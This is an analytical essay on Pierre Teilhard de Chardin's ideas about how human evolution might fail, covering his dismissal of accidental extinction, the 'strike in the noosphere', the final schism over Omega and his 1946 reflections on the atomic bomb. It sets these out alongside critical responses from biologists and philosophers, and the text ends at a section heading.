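# Teilhard de Chardin on how human evolution could fail: the loss of the will to live, the atomic bomb and a final refusal

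## Teilhard's theory of convergence and his case against accidental extinction

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who held that human evolution is still under way and has a destination. He thought human minds are drawing together into one organised whole, and that this movement ends in a centre he called Omega and identified with God. He also considered what could stop it. He dismissed some dangers, including comets, plagues and wars, but took two seriously. People might see no point in the work and stop doing it, which he called a strike in the noosphere, or humanity might divide at the very end between those who accept Omega and those who refuse it. He wrote most of this between the late 1930s and the early 1950s, and he also wrote about the first atomic bombs, which were dropped during that period.

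Teilhard came from the Auvergne, entered the Society of Jesus in 1899, took his doctorate in Paris in 1922 and spent most of the next two decades in China, where he worked on the site where Peking Man was found. His superiors let him publish on fossils but objected to the conclusions he drew from them. After he lectured on evolution and original sin, they stopped him from teaching, and for the rest of his life they refused him permission to publish his religious and philosophical work. He wrote the fullest statement of his theory, *The Phenomenon of Man* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1955), in Peking between June 1938 and June 1940, and added a postscript and appendix in 1948. He obeyed the ban, but the order's rule covered only living authors, so he left his manuscripts to friends, and the book came out in the year he died. *The Human Phenomenon*, a note on the book in the journal Theological Studies,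 points out that because of the ban, reviewers and critics could not examine these ideas while he was alive to respond.

### From matter to Omega

Teilhard's theory starts from the way matter combines. Atoms form molecules, molecules form cells and cells form animals, and at each stage the result has more parts in a tighter arrangement. He held that consciousness increases with this complexity. He also reasoned that because human beings are conscious and evolution makes nothing wholly from scratch, all matter, even a molecule, must have some trace of inwardness. He concluded that everything has a "within" as well as the outside that physics measures. He assigned the outside "tangential" energy, the ordinary physical kind, and the within "radial" energy, which draws things towards greater complexity and consciousness.

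Teilhard sees evolution as a rise of consciousness, so he traces its direction by the development of the brain. This leads him from the mammals to the primates, and from the primates to human beings. The primates kept their five fingers and unspecialised teeth, while the horse and the tiger became limited by their specialised hooves and fangs.

Teilhard thought evolution made a jump when humans acquired reflection, his word for the power of a consciousness to turn back on itself and know that it knows. He compared this threshold to the boiling point, at which a few more calories turn water to steam after it has absorbed heat for a long time. In his view, a slight anatomical change from ape to human brought a complete change of state. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he credits reflection with freedom of choice, foresight and the ability to plan. Thinking beings spread until they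 covered the planet. He had coined the word "noosphere" in 1925 for the layer of connected thought that lies over the biosphere, as the biosphere lies over the rock.

The later parts of Teilhard's theory all depend on the next step, convergence. Until humans appeared, each branch of the tree of life spread and then split into new branches. The human branch has not split, and Teilhard gives two causes. The Earth is round, so a population that has filled the available land must pack in tighter instead of scattering, and reflection allows people pressed together in this way to trade ideas, intermarry and merge their institutions. Julian Huxley, the evolutionary biologist who wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*, contrasts the single human species with about 8,500 species of birds and over half a million of insects. The observation is sound, but Teilhard extrapolates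 a long way from it. He equates evolution with the rise of consciousness, and the rise of consciousness with union, and concludes that more evolution must mean more union.

Teilhard argues that the converging lines of evolution, if extended, meet at a point he calls Omega. People who join in Omega remain distinct persons, because he believed that union makes its members more fully themselves, as it does the cells of a body or the members of a good team. He lists four attributes of Omega. *Autonomy* means that it is a centre in its own right and more than the sum of the minds around it. *Actuality* means that it exists now, because it unites people by love, and nobody can love what will exist only in a million years. *Irreversibility* means that it does not perish with the Earth and never loses what it has gathered. *Transcendence* means that, although it appears as the last term of evolution,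 it stands outside the series, beyond time and space. In the epilogue he finds all this confirmed in Christianity.

Teilhard concludes that Omega must be like this because it could not otherwise do what human action needs it to do. He argues in the same way about extinction.

### The disasters he set aside

Teilhard expected life on Earth to end. In his view, the planet has a limited lifespan and Omega lies beyond it, so mind must eventually separate from the planet. But he denied that the end could come too soon. In the chapter "The Ultimate Earth", under the heading "Prognostics to be set aside", he lists possible causes: colliding and exploding stars, the slow cooling of the world, a giant comet, an earthquake that makes the ground collapse, microbes, sterility, war, revolution, and a long senility that he thought might be worse than any of the others. He calls each of these "perfectly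 feasible" and writes that the comet could arrive at any moment, but he claims to have "higher reasons" for being sure that none of them will happen.

He begins with a fair complaint about an analogy. People die of accident, disease and old age, and so it seems natural that humanity should too. But when a person dies, another is there to carry on. Who carries on for humanity? The palaeontologist W. D. Matthew had suggested that a new thinking branch would soon take over. Teilhard replies that Matthew never says where on the tree of life it would sprout. From here the argument runs roughly as follows:

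1. Life began once on Earth, and thought began once.
2. Humanity is the leading shoot of the tree of life, and no other branch could replace it.
3. So the whole future of mind, and with it the point of cosmic evolution, rests on humanity alone.
4. A universe that produced thought and let it die before its time would be absurd.
5. The universe is not absurd.

Therefore humanity will not end early.

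The first two premises are biological, so a biologist could dispute them with evidence. In the first, the claim about life is safer than the claim about thought, since all known organisms share a common ancestry. The claim about thought depends on how sharply one defines reflection. Teilhard says that an animal that knew that it knew would long ago have multiplied its inventions. He is inferring a lack of reflection from a lack of technology, and a reflective animal without hands would fail that test. The third premise is part biology and part metaphysics, because he moves in a parenthesis from the future of mind on Earth to the future of the cosmos.

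Even if one grants him all three, they show only that the loss of humanity would be irreparable, not that it is unlikely. An irreparable loss is more reason to worry about the risk.

So the conclusion depends on the last two premises, which amount to a demand that the universe make sense. In "The Ultimate Earth", Teilhard says that the absurdity is something "already decided". He decided it some forty pages earlier, where he offers a choice. Either nature is closed to the human demand for a future, in which case thought is stillborn, or there is a way out into something without limit. He allows no middle case, such as a universe in which thought flourishes for ten million years and then stops. He admits that there is no tangible evidence for either side, only "rational invitations to an act of faith". He chooses hope because, he argues, the world has already achieved so many improbable things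 that it can be trusted to finish, and because the best guarantee that a thing will happen is that it appears "vitally necessary".

Neither reason supports his conclusion. Any species still alive to look back will find an unbroken run of luck, so humanity's past survival doesn't show that it will continue to survive. In the second reason, Teilhard confuses what people need to believe with what is true. Perhaps nobody would work for the future without hope of success, but that hope could still be false.

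### "Not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly"

Teilhard concludes with those words that humanity must reach the goal, though not of necessity. This sounds like a contradiction, since anything that will infallibly happen seems to be necessary. Two readings make sense of it.

One argument is statistical. In the 1948 postscript, Teilhard says that progress depends on chance at the bottom and freedom at the top, and that among very large numbers of people the process tends to make itself infallible. He had already argued in *Faith in Peace* (January 1947) that human freedom may go wrong in detail but cannot err "statistically". If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of finding the way forward, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million and *N* at two billion, about the world population in 1940, the chance of total failure is less than 1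 in 10^868.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Large numbers improve a search party's chances when its members look in different places, but they don't protect against a comet, which strikes everyone at once. For dangers of that kind, *N* is 1, because there is one planet and one humanity. Convergence makes the problem worse, because the more closely a species is knit together, the more its members share one another's mistakes.

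The other reading is theological and fits the wording better. In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas discusses whether someone who prepares for grace is bound to receive it. He says the preparation does not guarantee grace insofar as it comes from free will, but insofar as it comes from God it has a necessity "not indeed of coercion, but of infallibility", because God's intention cannot fail. Teilhard, who had studied theology for four years, names no source for his phrase, but it clearly resembles Aquinas's. On this reading, accidents and free choices are real and nothing forces any single step of human history, but the outcome is certain because God wills it.

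By 1948 Teilhard was separating the two claims. In the postscript he denies that success is "necessary, inevitable and certain", and in a footnote he adds that for a Christian it has a guarantee in God incarnate, which lies outside the method of the book. In *The Directions and Conditions of the Future*, finished in June 1948, he says that calculation makes him ready to bet on humanity, while a Christian may be certain, though even this certainty does not remove the believer's ordinary anxieties. This position is defensible, but in the chapter of 1938–40 he claims the believer's certainty within a work he asks readers to take "purely and simply as a scientific treatise".

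In the 1948 essay he also gives ordinary reasons for discounting particular disasters. A change in the sun is unlikely to coincide with human development, since a few million years are so little on the astronomical scale. Disease will not eliminate an animal so farsighted and so widespread. He calls the chance that a rash or criminal experiment might blow up the world negligible, and relies on an "instinct of planetary preservation". Each of these reasons is open to dispute, especially the last, but they have the merit that new facts could show them to be wrong. Arguing this way also leads him to a danger he cannot dismiss, which is that food might run out. Fairfield Osborn's book *Our Plundered Planet* had persuaded him of this. Population was climbing almost vertically, by his figures from 400 million in the seventeenth century to over 2,000 million by 1940, while bad husbandry ruined arable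 land on every continent. He expected science to find substitutes for coal and oil, but he was not sure it could do the same for food.

### Why long survival would not console him

In *The End of the Species*, which he completed in New York on 9 December 1952, Teilhard rejects both parts of the seemingly obvious answer to worries about comets, which is to last as long as possible and to move to other planets before this one gives out.

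Teilhard accepts that species die out. Palaeontologists could by then estimate their average lifespan in millions of years, and he thinks this half-suppressed knowledge lay beneath the gloom of his time. Writers who wished to comfort the public had two arguments. The first was that an average phylum lasts tens of millions of years, and that humans should last far longer because they had removed their competitors and begun to attack the causes of ageing. The second was that space travel would let humans leave an exhausted Earth. Teilhard calls such consolations "intolerable". They postpone the fear without removing it, and he thinks they are also scientifically false, because they picture a species that spreads out and slowly runs down, whereas humanity is converging. In his view, a converging species should end in a kind of ripening, a "critical point" at which mind passes out of time and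 space.

Teilhard's emphasis changed more than his doctrine. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he had looked forward to an immense period ahead, and had compared the newly emerged human species with animal groups that lasted some eighty million years on average. He continued to expect a long future, but came to insist that its length was no help if the species still died out at the end.

Teilhard's objection to mere postponement is convincing to anyone who agrees with him that only permanent results are worth working for, but many people willingly work for results that will not last forever. As for the scientific claim, a population can grow more closely connected and still die out, and nothing in the trend towards unity indicates an exit from space and time. Teilhard argues that the forecast of such an exit extends the present trend better than any rival. He also argues that it does more than any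 rival to steady people against pessimism, but that is only a reason to want the forecast to be true.

### Does evolution have a main line?

The argument from irreplaceability also requires that evolution have a direction and that humanity be at the front of it. Otherwise, the death of humanity may be a terrible loss, but it is the loss of one species among millions, not a failure on a cosmic scale.

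In a review that shares the book's title, *The Phenomenon of Man*, the British biologist Peter Medawar (1961) denied that there was any such direction. He thought most of the book was nonsense and spent much of the review attacking its style, but he also made a short, serious objection that no scientific evidence supports the idea that evolution has a "main track or privileged axis". By his account, Teilhard finds one by setting aside plants, which have no nervous systems, and insects, which are awkward for the theory, so that the remaining lines lead to bigger brains. He also accused Teilhard of using "energy" and "tension" as metaphors while keeping the authority that the words have in physics. He accepted that "radial energy" may correspond to something real, namely the amount of information in an organism's genetic instructions, which is greater in a human egg than in a bacterium. But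 he considered it a conceit to treat information as a measure of consciousness.

Huxley had read the same pages with admiration. He and Teilhard had met in Paris in 1946 and found that they had been working along parallel lines, and his introduction praises a speculation that rests on "a massive array of fact". He accepted that culture continues evolution by other means and that humanity is converging. His reservations were polite but large. He preferred to call complexity a precondition of mind, not its cause. He found the account of Omega unclear, and would have preferred to treat it as a new state of organisation beyond which nobody can yet see. He could not follow Teilhard in reconciling evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity. Medawar retorts that this reconciliation is what the book is about, and on the question of extinction he is right. Teilhard had treated humanity's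 success as guaranteed, but Huxley, the most favourable scientific reader of the day, ends by saying that humanity can realise immense possibilities on condition that it increases its knowledge and its love.

Other biologists were closer to Medawar on the question of direction. Teilhard used the term orthogenesis, the idea that a lineage develops along a set line. *The Human Phenomenon*, a note friendly to him, reports that the idea was in disrepute among biologists, especially where it hinted at an inner force. The note suggests a milder meaning, that each development limits what can come next. That is true, but it doesn't give a lineage a goal. The note adds that the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson thought Teilhard's book primarily religious. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, Teilhard concedes that neo-Darwinism, which explains complex organisms by the selection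 of chance variations, had the upper hand. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky opened his critical essay, *Teilhard de Chardin and the Orientation of Evolution* (1968), by discussing the different sources from which people try to understand the universe, of which science is one. That seems the right place to begin, because the main axis is an interpretation that Teilhard brings to the fossils.

Fossils show that the most complex organisms today are more complex than any alive three billion years ago. Stephen Jay Gould, in *Full House* (1996), explained this without assuming a drive towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it can be, so random change could at first make it more complex but hardly any simpler. A few lineages became much more complex, while most living things remained bacteria. Simon Conway Morris, in *Life's Solution* (2003), argued instead that separate lineages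 evolve the same solutions so often that something like human intelligence was bound to appear.

Conway Morris's view weakens Teilhard's argument in another way, even though it seems to support him. If evolution tends so strongly towards intelligence, another branch could reach it after humans had gone, and humanity would be replaceable. But there is little sign of such a tendency if thought arose only once and could never arise again. Teilhard makes both claims. He says that thought had "just one season", and in the postscript he says that life is everywhere under pressure and will resume its advance wherever conditions allow. He also says that evolution seems to have slowed in every non-human branch since humans arrived, which might explain why no successor is in sight. But if humans caused the slowdown, by crowding out or subduing everything else, it would end when they disappeared.

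## Two forms of refusal: losing the will to live and the final schism

Teilhard trusted the universe to keep comets and plagues from ending humanity too soon. He saw the real danger in human will, because the universe cannot make people want to continue.

In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin traces this danger to heredity. Animals have no say in what their lineage becomes. Humans inherit chromosomes too, but they also pass on what they have learned, so the species' progress depends on how hard each generation works with what it receives. Evolution now continues through creatures who can think about it and may decline to go on. In his phrase, evolution "can give itself or refuse itself". He considered two forms of refusal. People might lose the will to go on, or they might keep all their will and energy but reject God at the very end.

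### Strikes in the noosphere

In the pages headed "The Problem of Action", Teilhard looks for the source of modern anxiety. He first considers sheer size, with galaxies hundreds of thousands of light years apart, an endless past and a thousand million other people. He thinks this immensity crushes people who picture the universe as static or cyclical, but stops doing so once they see it as evolving and themselves as part of the movement. Half of modern uneasiness, he says, would then turn into happiness. The other half is worse, because the discovery of evolution causes it. People who have learned that the world is going somewhere want to know whether it will arrive, and nobody can tell them. He calls this anxiety the "sickness of the dead end".

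Teilhard returned to these fears in January 1949, in *A Phenomenon of Counter-Evolution in Human Biology, or The Existential Fear*. There he attributes them to the size of the cosmos, human isolation and the threat of losing one's personality. His remedy is again to see the universe as converging on a centre. The title classes the fear as a biological event that works against evolution.

He compares the dead end to a strike in industry. Hunger, sex and rivalry had been enough to keep life moving, and workers had long accepted their lot without thinking about it, until they began to think. The nineteenth century saw the first systematic strikes in industry, and he expects the next to bring at least the threat of "strikes in the noosphere". People will ask whether the game is worth playing, he argues, and no power can force them to keep playing. In *The Grand Option*, an essay he finished in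 Paris on 3 March 1939, while he was still writing the book, he adds that the question will spread from a few clear-sighted people to the mass as the collective effort demands more of each person. He compares the worker for progress to an ant that slaves itself to death so that its fellow slaves may live.

Teilhard says the strikers would ask for "a basic wage", the assurance that they have the room and the chance to develop to their utmost limits. He also holds that consciousness has no upper limit, since every gain in understanding opens the way to another, and that stopping it anywhere would cheat it. The wage is therefore an open future without total death, in which what thought has achieved never disappears. He says that a human being, unlike an animal that may run headlong over a precipice, will never take a step in a direction he knows to be blocked.

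Without that assurance people would lose what he calls the taste for life, and humanity would soon stop inventing and building, even if it had plenty of energy and strong immediate fears and desires. Habit might carry it along for a few years. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences* he used this argument against the theorists of 1947 who forecast the human future from food, fuel and the probable age of the Earth. They treated human drive as a constant, but it can weaken, and he wrote that humanity could wither even among "mountains of coal".

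He made the same complaint in *The Zest for Living*, a lecture he gave in 1950 to the Congrès Universel des Croyants, an interreligious group in France. In her essay *Feeding the Zest for Life*, the scholar of religion Ursula King quotes a passage where he observes that thousands of engineers and economists study the world's coal, oil and uranium while nobody surveys the zest for life, takes its temperature or tries to increase it. His emphasis had changed since 1940. In "The Problem of Action" he used the strike mostly to argue that the universe must meet the strikers' demand, because otherwise evolution would end, and it must not end. In the lecture he treated the taste for life as something that people can neglect and that is "to some degree our responsibility". He assigned much of that responsibility to the religions, because he thought people needed above all to know that there is a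 way out beyond death.

*Man's Place in Nature*, which King also quotes, lists a "will to do" among the conditions for success, along with practical know-how, a habitable planet and enough bread, metals and brains. Teilhard says that if the planet or the supplies gave out before humanity matured, life on Earth would have failed, and the attempt could only begin again elsewhere. He had argued that humanity was safe because nothing could replace it, but if mind can try again on another planet, the loss of humanity would be only a local one.

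### From "vitally necessary" to true

Teilhard thought he had established more than a need for hope. Between a closed universe and a limitless way out he allows no half-way house, because progress is "all or nothing". He mentions Pascal, who held that it is prudent to bet on God because the possible gain is infinite, and says that his own case is stronger than a wager because logic favours one side. The logic appears to be this:

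1. Thinking beings will work for the future only if they expect the results to last for ever.
2. Evolution now continues only through their work.
3. Evolution will continue.
4. So they will go on expecting the results to last for ever.
5. So the results will last for ever.

The third step assumes the success that is in question. Even granting that success, the fifth step does not follow from the fourth, because a false expectation would keep people at work just as well as a true one. To close the gap, Teilhard has to assume that no creature in the universe has a need that cannot be met. His "best guarantee", that a thing appears vitally necessary, only expresses his trust that this is so.

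*The Grand Option* reaches the same conclusion by elimination. It considers four options: to give up, to withdraw from the world into mysticism, to cultivate one's individuality apart from others, or to join in the unification of humanity. Nobody can step outside the universe to see where it is heading, so Teilhard judges the options by the growth of consciousness, which is what life has produced so far. By this test, giving up is contradictory for a creature that exists because of that growth. Withdrawal is premature, he argues, because much thought and love would be missing if civilisation had stopped at the time of the Buddha, and one does not pick a fruit while it is still growing. Isolation brings brief intensity and then general disintegration. That leaves unification, which Teilhard concludes "must be true" because it alone preserves the dignity and aspirations of living beings.

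The first elimination is weak, since a man who comes from a long line of soldiers may still refuse to enlist. But the larger mistake is in the last sentence, and Teilhard himself gives the objection to it earlier in the essay. There he refuses to treat the choice as a matter of temperament, because each road corresponds to a different kind of universe and only one of these universes exists. He is right about that, so showing that one road is by far the best for consciousness would not show that the universe contains it.

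By 1947 Teilhard had turned the inference into a general principle. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution* he claims that whatever human inventiveness requires has "experimental and physical reality", as the dimensions of space and time do, unless the world is built with a flaw that dooms it to fail. He says inventiveness requires consciousness to survive the end of the planet and to preserve each person's own centre, which a merely collective mind would lose. He then suggests that, of all imaginable universes, the real one is the most "activating", meaning that it most stimulates the thinking beings inside it. By that rule, the most encouraging theory would always be true. The exception for a flawed world is the honest part of the passage, because it allows that pessimists could be right.

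Four years later, in *Can Biology, Taken to its Extreme Limit, Enable us to Emerge into the Transcendent?*, Teilhard argues for God in the same way. He says that if people thought the universe was closed, with no escape from total death, they would lose their zest for life and evolution would halt, so evolution can continue only if people see it as irreversible. So far, this is a claim about what people must believe.

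A better argument starts from the same material. William James pointed out in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that faith in a fact can help to create the fact: someone who trusts that others will like him is more likely to be liked. Similarly, confidence in the future may make research and peace more likely to succeed. *Overcoming Existential Dread*, a sympathetic modern account from the Center for Christogenesis, uses Teilhard in a similar way. It treats the "vital necessity" as the zest itself, which helps people overcome despair and apathy, and Omega as a future for them to make real. This is sensible, but it gives up the guarantee, because human confidence cannot create an Omega that, on Teilhard's own account, already exists outside time.

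### Do people work for what will perish?

Teilhard's claim that people cannot work without hope is separate from the question of whether that hope is true. In a footnote to "The Problem of Action", he denies that there is any such thing as the energy of despair, and explains apparent cases as "hope against hope". This protects his claim a little too well, because any effort that seems to come from despair can then be counted as proof of hidden hope.

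In any case, Teilhard's argument depends on people needing hope for something permanent, not just hope of some kind, and they plainly do without it. Nurses look after patients who will die within the week, and farmers grow food that will be gone in a year. Physicists have known since the 1850s that usable energy runs down, and they still do physics. The bored engineer shows that human drive rises and falls, which is a fair point against the forecasters of 1947. But he usually complains about pay or pointless tasks, and a better job would probably cure his boredom even if its results didn't last forever.

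Teilhard replies that people have not yet absorbed the news, and that the question whether the game is worth playing has "hardly been formulated". So the strike may still come. But in the postscript of 1948 he concedes, awkwardly for his argument, that an isolated individual may manage to accept his own complete annihilation. He says that humanity as a whole would have to strike, because the labour is too heavy and too long for a perishable result. Humanity has no will apart from the wills of its members, however, and if each of them can work for something that will not last, it is hard to see who would strike.

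The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a truer version of the worry in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to suppose that they will live out their normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die, or that the whole species has become infertile. He thinks many people would then lose interest in much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, even though their own lives would be no shorter. To that extent, Teilhard was right that people depend on a future they will not see. Scheffler also notices that humanity's eventual end troubles people little. Audiences laugh when a boy in the film *Annie Hall* gives up his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart.

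The difference is how far away the end is. An end fifty years away might well produce something like Teilhard's strike, while an end a billion years away seems to leave most people's daily lives much as they were. Most human effort goes on between the extremes of total death tomorrow and no death ever, so the choice is not all or nothing, at least as a matter of motive.

### Three accounts of the last choice

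The second refusal can happen while humanity still has its energy and its taste for life. Humanity has grown united and powerful, and must decide what its power is for. A campaign to raise the zest for living would not protect against this refusal, and might even make the rebels more vigorous.

The earliest account is in *A Note on Progress*, a 1920 essay that opens Teilhard de Chardin's *The Future of Mankind* (1959). He offers no hope there of abolishing suffering on Earth. He thinks progress leads to adulthood, when humanity holds its whole past and future in its hands and can choose with full knowledge for the first time. It must choose between "arrogant autonomy" and "loving excentration", which means moving one's centre out of oneself and into another. He also calls this choice "revolt or adoration". Humanity chooses collectively, in a single act in which all people, including the dead,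 support one another. In a footnote he says he is trying to show only that a way lies open to humanity, not that a necessary or infallible line of progress exists. He compares it to the way open to each individual, who may refuse it, though refusal means sin and damnation.

The second account, *The End of the World*, is an extract from a longer work dated Tientsin, 25 March 1924, and it closes *The Future of Mankind*. In it, people say yes or no to God individually, though by now they form something like a single consciousness. All of them long to escape from the Earth, but they divide over why. Some want to master the world even more fully. Others, who accept the word of Christ, wait for the world to die so that they may enter God with it. Teilhard says the Scriptures teach this schism, and he does not derive it from biology. He cites no verse, but 2 Thessalonians speaks of a falling away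 before the return of Christ. In Teilhard's account that return, the Parousia, follows the schism at once.

Teilhard's account of the losers is brief. They suffer the "conscious agonies of an interminable decomposition". This is hell in his system's terms, where union makes a person more fully himself and separation takes him apart. It is also a grim consequence of irreversibility. Teilhard wanted a universe in which no person is ever lost, and in such a universe those who refuse cannot cease to exist.

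The third account, "The Ultimate" in *The Phenomenon of Man*, keeps the schism as one of two possibilities. On the first hypothesis, evil shrinks as the end approaches. Science conquers disease and hunger, hatred disappears, and the final convergence takes place in peace, but also in extreme tension, because Teilhard does not want this confused with old dreams of an earthly paradise. On the second, evil grows alongside good and peaks in some new form. People might use their combined powers under brute force, or try to fulfil themselves collectively in humanity alone instead of in something greater. The noosphere would then split between two objects of worship, just as the planet became exhausted.

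Teilhard does not say whether he expects the peaceful ending or the divided one. He tells readers to work towards the peaceful ending as an ideal, and it fits his theory better, though the divided ending fits Christian tradition better. He also argues from experience that the divided ending should be taken seriously, because nothing in the past has escaped the law that evil grows along with good. The obvious worry about the peaceful ending is that the final generation would have to be the first exception to this law.

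Teilhard does not say in this chapter what becomes of those who refuse. Love detaches from the Earth only the part of humanity that agrees to "cross the threshold", and presumably the rest stay behind on an exhausted planet. He had said in the previous chapter that the human soul escapes at death by turning back to Omega, but he never explains where a soul goes if it will not turn. He had answered that question in 1924 with the agonies he described then, but he may have thought the answer out of place in a book he presented as a scientific treatise.

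### Whether a fraction counts as humanity

Teilhard counts a divided ending as a success. He writes that the event gets all its value from the liberation of "that percentage of the universe" which has completed its synthesis, and he calls the end an ecstasy whether it comes in concord or in discord.

His faith in large numbers makes the divided ending more likely. He relied on the size of the population to make it unlikely that everyone would go wrong, but the same arithmetic makes it unlikely that everyone will go right. If each of two billion people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing Omega, about two thousand would refuse, and the chance that nobody would refuse would be less than 1 in 10^868. If people's choices depend on one another, as they do in the single collective act of 1920, unanimous acceptance becomes much more likely, but so does unanimous refusal.

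The footnote of 1920 does not outright contradict the claim that humanity will reach its goal "infallibly", since Teilhard says there only that he is not trying to prove an infallible line of progress. The comparison with damnation is a more serious objection. In Catholic teaching, an individual can refuse God for good. If humanity is in the same position, it can refuse as a whole, and so is not certain to reach its goal.

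Teilhard hints at his best solution in *The Grand Option*, where he says that people are bound to choose convergence "in the majority and freely". The outcome is certain, though any given person may still refuse. This is consistent if read with Aquinas's idea of an infallibility that does not coerce, since God ensures that enough people accept without forcing any of them. Catholics believe something similar about the Church, which is promised to last even though its members have no such promise about themselves. The schism is then compatible with "infallibly", and only a universal refusal is ruled out, on the basis of God's word rather than fossil evidence.

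The guarantee therefore no longer covers humanity as a whole. Teilhard's essay of 1939 referred to a majority, but by 1940 he refers to a "fraction" and sets no minimum for it. A few thousand contemplatives out of many billions would be enough. Yet he had argued that the human species is distinguished by folding together where other species branch, and he calls the schism a "ramification", the last of them. The strikers in "The Problem of Action" had wanted to know whether their common work would come to anything, and on this reading it will do so only for those who say yes.

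## The 1946 essay on the atomic bomb and the prediction of peace

The atomic bomb did not fit Teilhard's division between accidents and refusals. It could kill on the scale of the plagues he had set aside, but only if people chose to use it, and he had thought the real danger lay in human choice. He discussed the bomb in *Some Reflections on the Spiritual Repercussions of the Atom Bomb*, an essay that the French Jesuit journal *Études* published in September 1946. He concluded that the bomb would end war and that humanity would come out of the shock more united.

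### The test without the two cities

Teilhard's subject is how the atomic bomb affected the people who invented it. He says at the start that he will neither discuss nor defend the morality of releasing atomic energy. He leaves its political control to "worldly technicians", adding only that they must treat it as an international problem. The United States had proposed an international atomic authority to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed the plan and it was never adopted.

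Some people had argued that the physicists should have destroyed their discovery. TIME's *Doubts & Fears*, a round-up of reactions from 1945, quotes a newspaper reader who wanted to dump the whole thing in the ocean, and reports the physicist James Chadwick as saying that some of his colleagues had refused to work on the bomb. Teilhard replies that everyone has a duty to pursue knowledge and action to the end, and that no force on earth could restrain human thought anyway. The first reply is a moral defence of the release, which he had just said he would not offer. The second is plausible for the discovery of fission, which German chemists had published in 1939, but building a bomb and dropping it each required a further decision. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project in 1944, once he learned that Germany was not making a bomb. His departure did not stop the project, but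 others could have made the same choice.

When Teilhard writes of the release of atomic energy, he means the first test. He never names Hiroshima or Nagasaki. His closest reference to the bombings is "the quicker ending of the war", one of the things he supposes did not matter to the experimenters in the last minute before the explosion. In 2020 the historian Alex Wellerstein compared estimates of the death toll in the two cities and found that they range from about 110,000 to about 210,000.

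Other Catholics wrote mainly about the morality of the bomb. The editorial *spires or tombs* in *America*, the American Jesuits' magazine, called the moral issues "extremely grave" and pointed out that nobody could confine such a weapon to a military target. The Catholic Textbook Project's *The "Second Coming in Wrath"* notes that the magazine *Commonweal* said the names Hiroshima and Nagasaki stood for American guilt and shame, and that Nagasaki was the centre of Japanese Catholicism. Teilhard quotes *The New Yorker* on the need for world government. On 31 August 1946, probably too late for him to use it, the magazine devoted a whole issue to John Hersey's report on six survivors of Hiroshima, one of them a Jesuit.

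Teilhard did have a source that mentioned Japan. In a footnote he says that witnesses of the test found themselves praying, and he cites the appendices of an "Official Report". This is almost certainly Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the project, whose last appendix is a press release about the test. The release (War Department, 1945) quotes General Thomas Farrell, who was in the control shelter, as saying that most of those present were praying harder than ever before. It also refers to the destruction in Japan on the day it was issued, and it places the test at Alamogordo in New Mexico. Teilhard puts it in Arizona throughout. That mistake doesn't affect his argument, but leaving out the bombed cities weakens it, because an invention's effect on its inventors surely depends on how they use it. *Theology after Hiroshima* (1985) quotes the American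 theologian Henry Wieman, who wrote in 1946 that the bomb on Hiroshima had cut history in two. Teilhard also saw a break in history, but he dated it to the desert test three weeks earlier.

### Five effects on the inventors

Teilhard describes a chain of effects that begins with a new sense of power. Fire, farming, steam and electricity had only harnessed forces already loose in the world, he says, and each was "a new sail hoisted to catch a new wind". With the atom, in his view, people had broken into the sources of matter and taken a power that had seemed to belong to the stars. The contrast is weaker than he thought. Fission releases energy already in the uranium, the stars run on fusion, and in 1972 French scientists discovered that a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, had kept up its own chain reaction about two billion years ago. His account of the mood is also selective. He describes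 exaltation, but Farrell, in the report he cites, also recalled a feeling that it was blasphemous to tamper with forces reserved to the Almighty.

Teilhard turns next to confidence in method. He supposes that the experimenters were gripped less by the thought of destruction than by the question of whether all their equations would prove true. Farrell remembered strong doubts about whether the bomb would go off, which supports half of this, but he also said that everyone in the room knew its awful potential. Teilhard says the explosion vindicated mathematics and also research in large teams, which had done in three years what might have taken isolated researchers a century. He infers that nothing in the universe can resist a large enough and sufficiently organised group of minds, and he expects such groups to create living matter, control heredity, remodel the body with hormones and readjust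 the soul through psychoanalysis. That is a great deal to infer from one success. His forecast about heredity was a good one, since doctors can now treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's genes. But physicists have worked on controlled fusion since the early 1950s and have yet to build a commercial fusion power station.

Teilhard derives a duty from this power. He says that life produced mind by instinct and that mind must now take over the work, so humanity "can" and therefore "must" assist in its own becoming. He gives no argument for the "must". If people can remodel human nature, they need to decide which parts to change, and they might well decide to leave some alone.

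The fourth effect is a cure for boredom, which he calls "Public Enemy No. 1". Machines now do much of the production and even the calculation, leaving people with energy they cannot use, and he expects this surplus to peak once nuclear power does useful work. Individuals use it for selfish aims and nations, "for want of a better object", for war. This is the strike in the noosphere again, but it comes from having too little to do rather than from doubting whether the work will last, as the strikers in *The Phenomenon of Man* did. The Archbishop of Canterbury had a similar worry in 1945, when, according to TIME, he said that atomic energy would bring more leisure and that great comfort was a more dangerous temptation than great danger.

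Teilhard's idea of surplus energy helps explain why people are restless in peacetime, and he knew the appeal of war at first hand. He had served as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, and in 1917 he published an essay on his nostalgia for the front. But the idea explains poorly why wars start. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that civil wars since 1945 had been more likely to break out in poorer countries, where people have the least surplus energy.

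Teilhard thinks the atom cures boredom because it gives people a taste for "super-creativeness" that they will never lose. The last effect is that they must then decide what to create for. They can choose a Promethean spirit of force, in which humanity takes possession of a hostile universe for its own sake, or a Christian spirit of love, in which it struggles towards a higher centre and is united with it. He declines to argue the matter at length but says that only the Christian spirit can give the universe its full coherence. In his other writings, this choice leads to the final schism, and here he warns that fierce conflict may begin again over it, though "by other means". He therefore predicts an end to armed war but does not promise agreement about God.

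### Two reasons why war would end

Teilhard argues, for two reasons, that the atomic bomb will eliminate war, although he knew that many people expected humanity to destroy itself with it.

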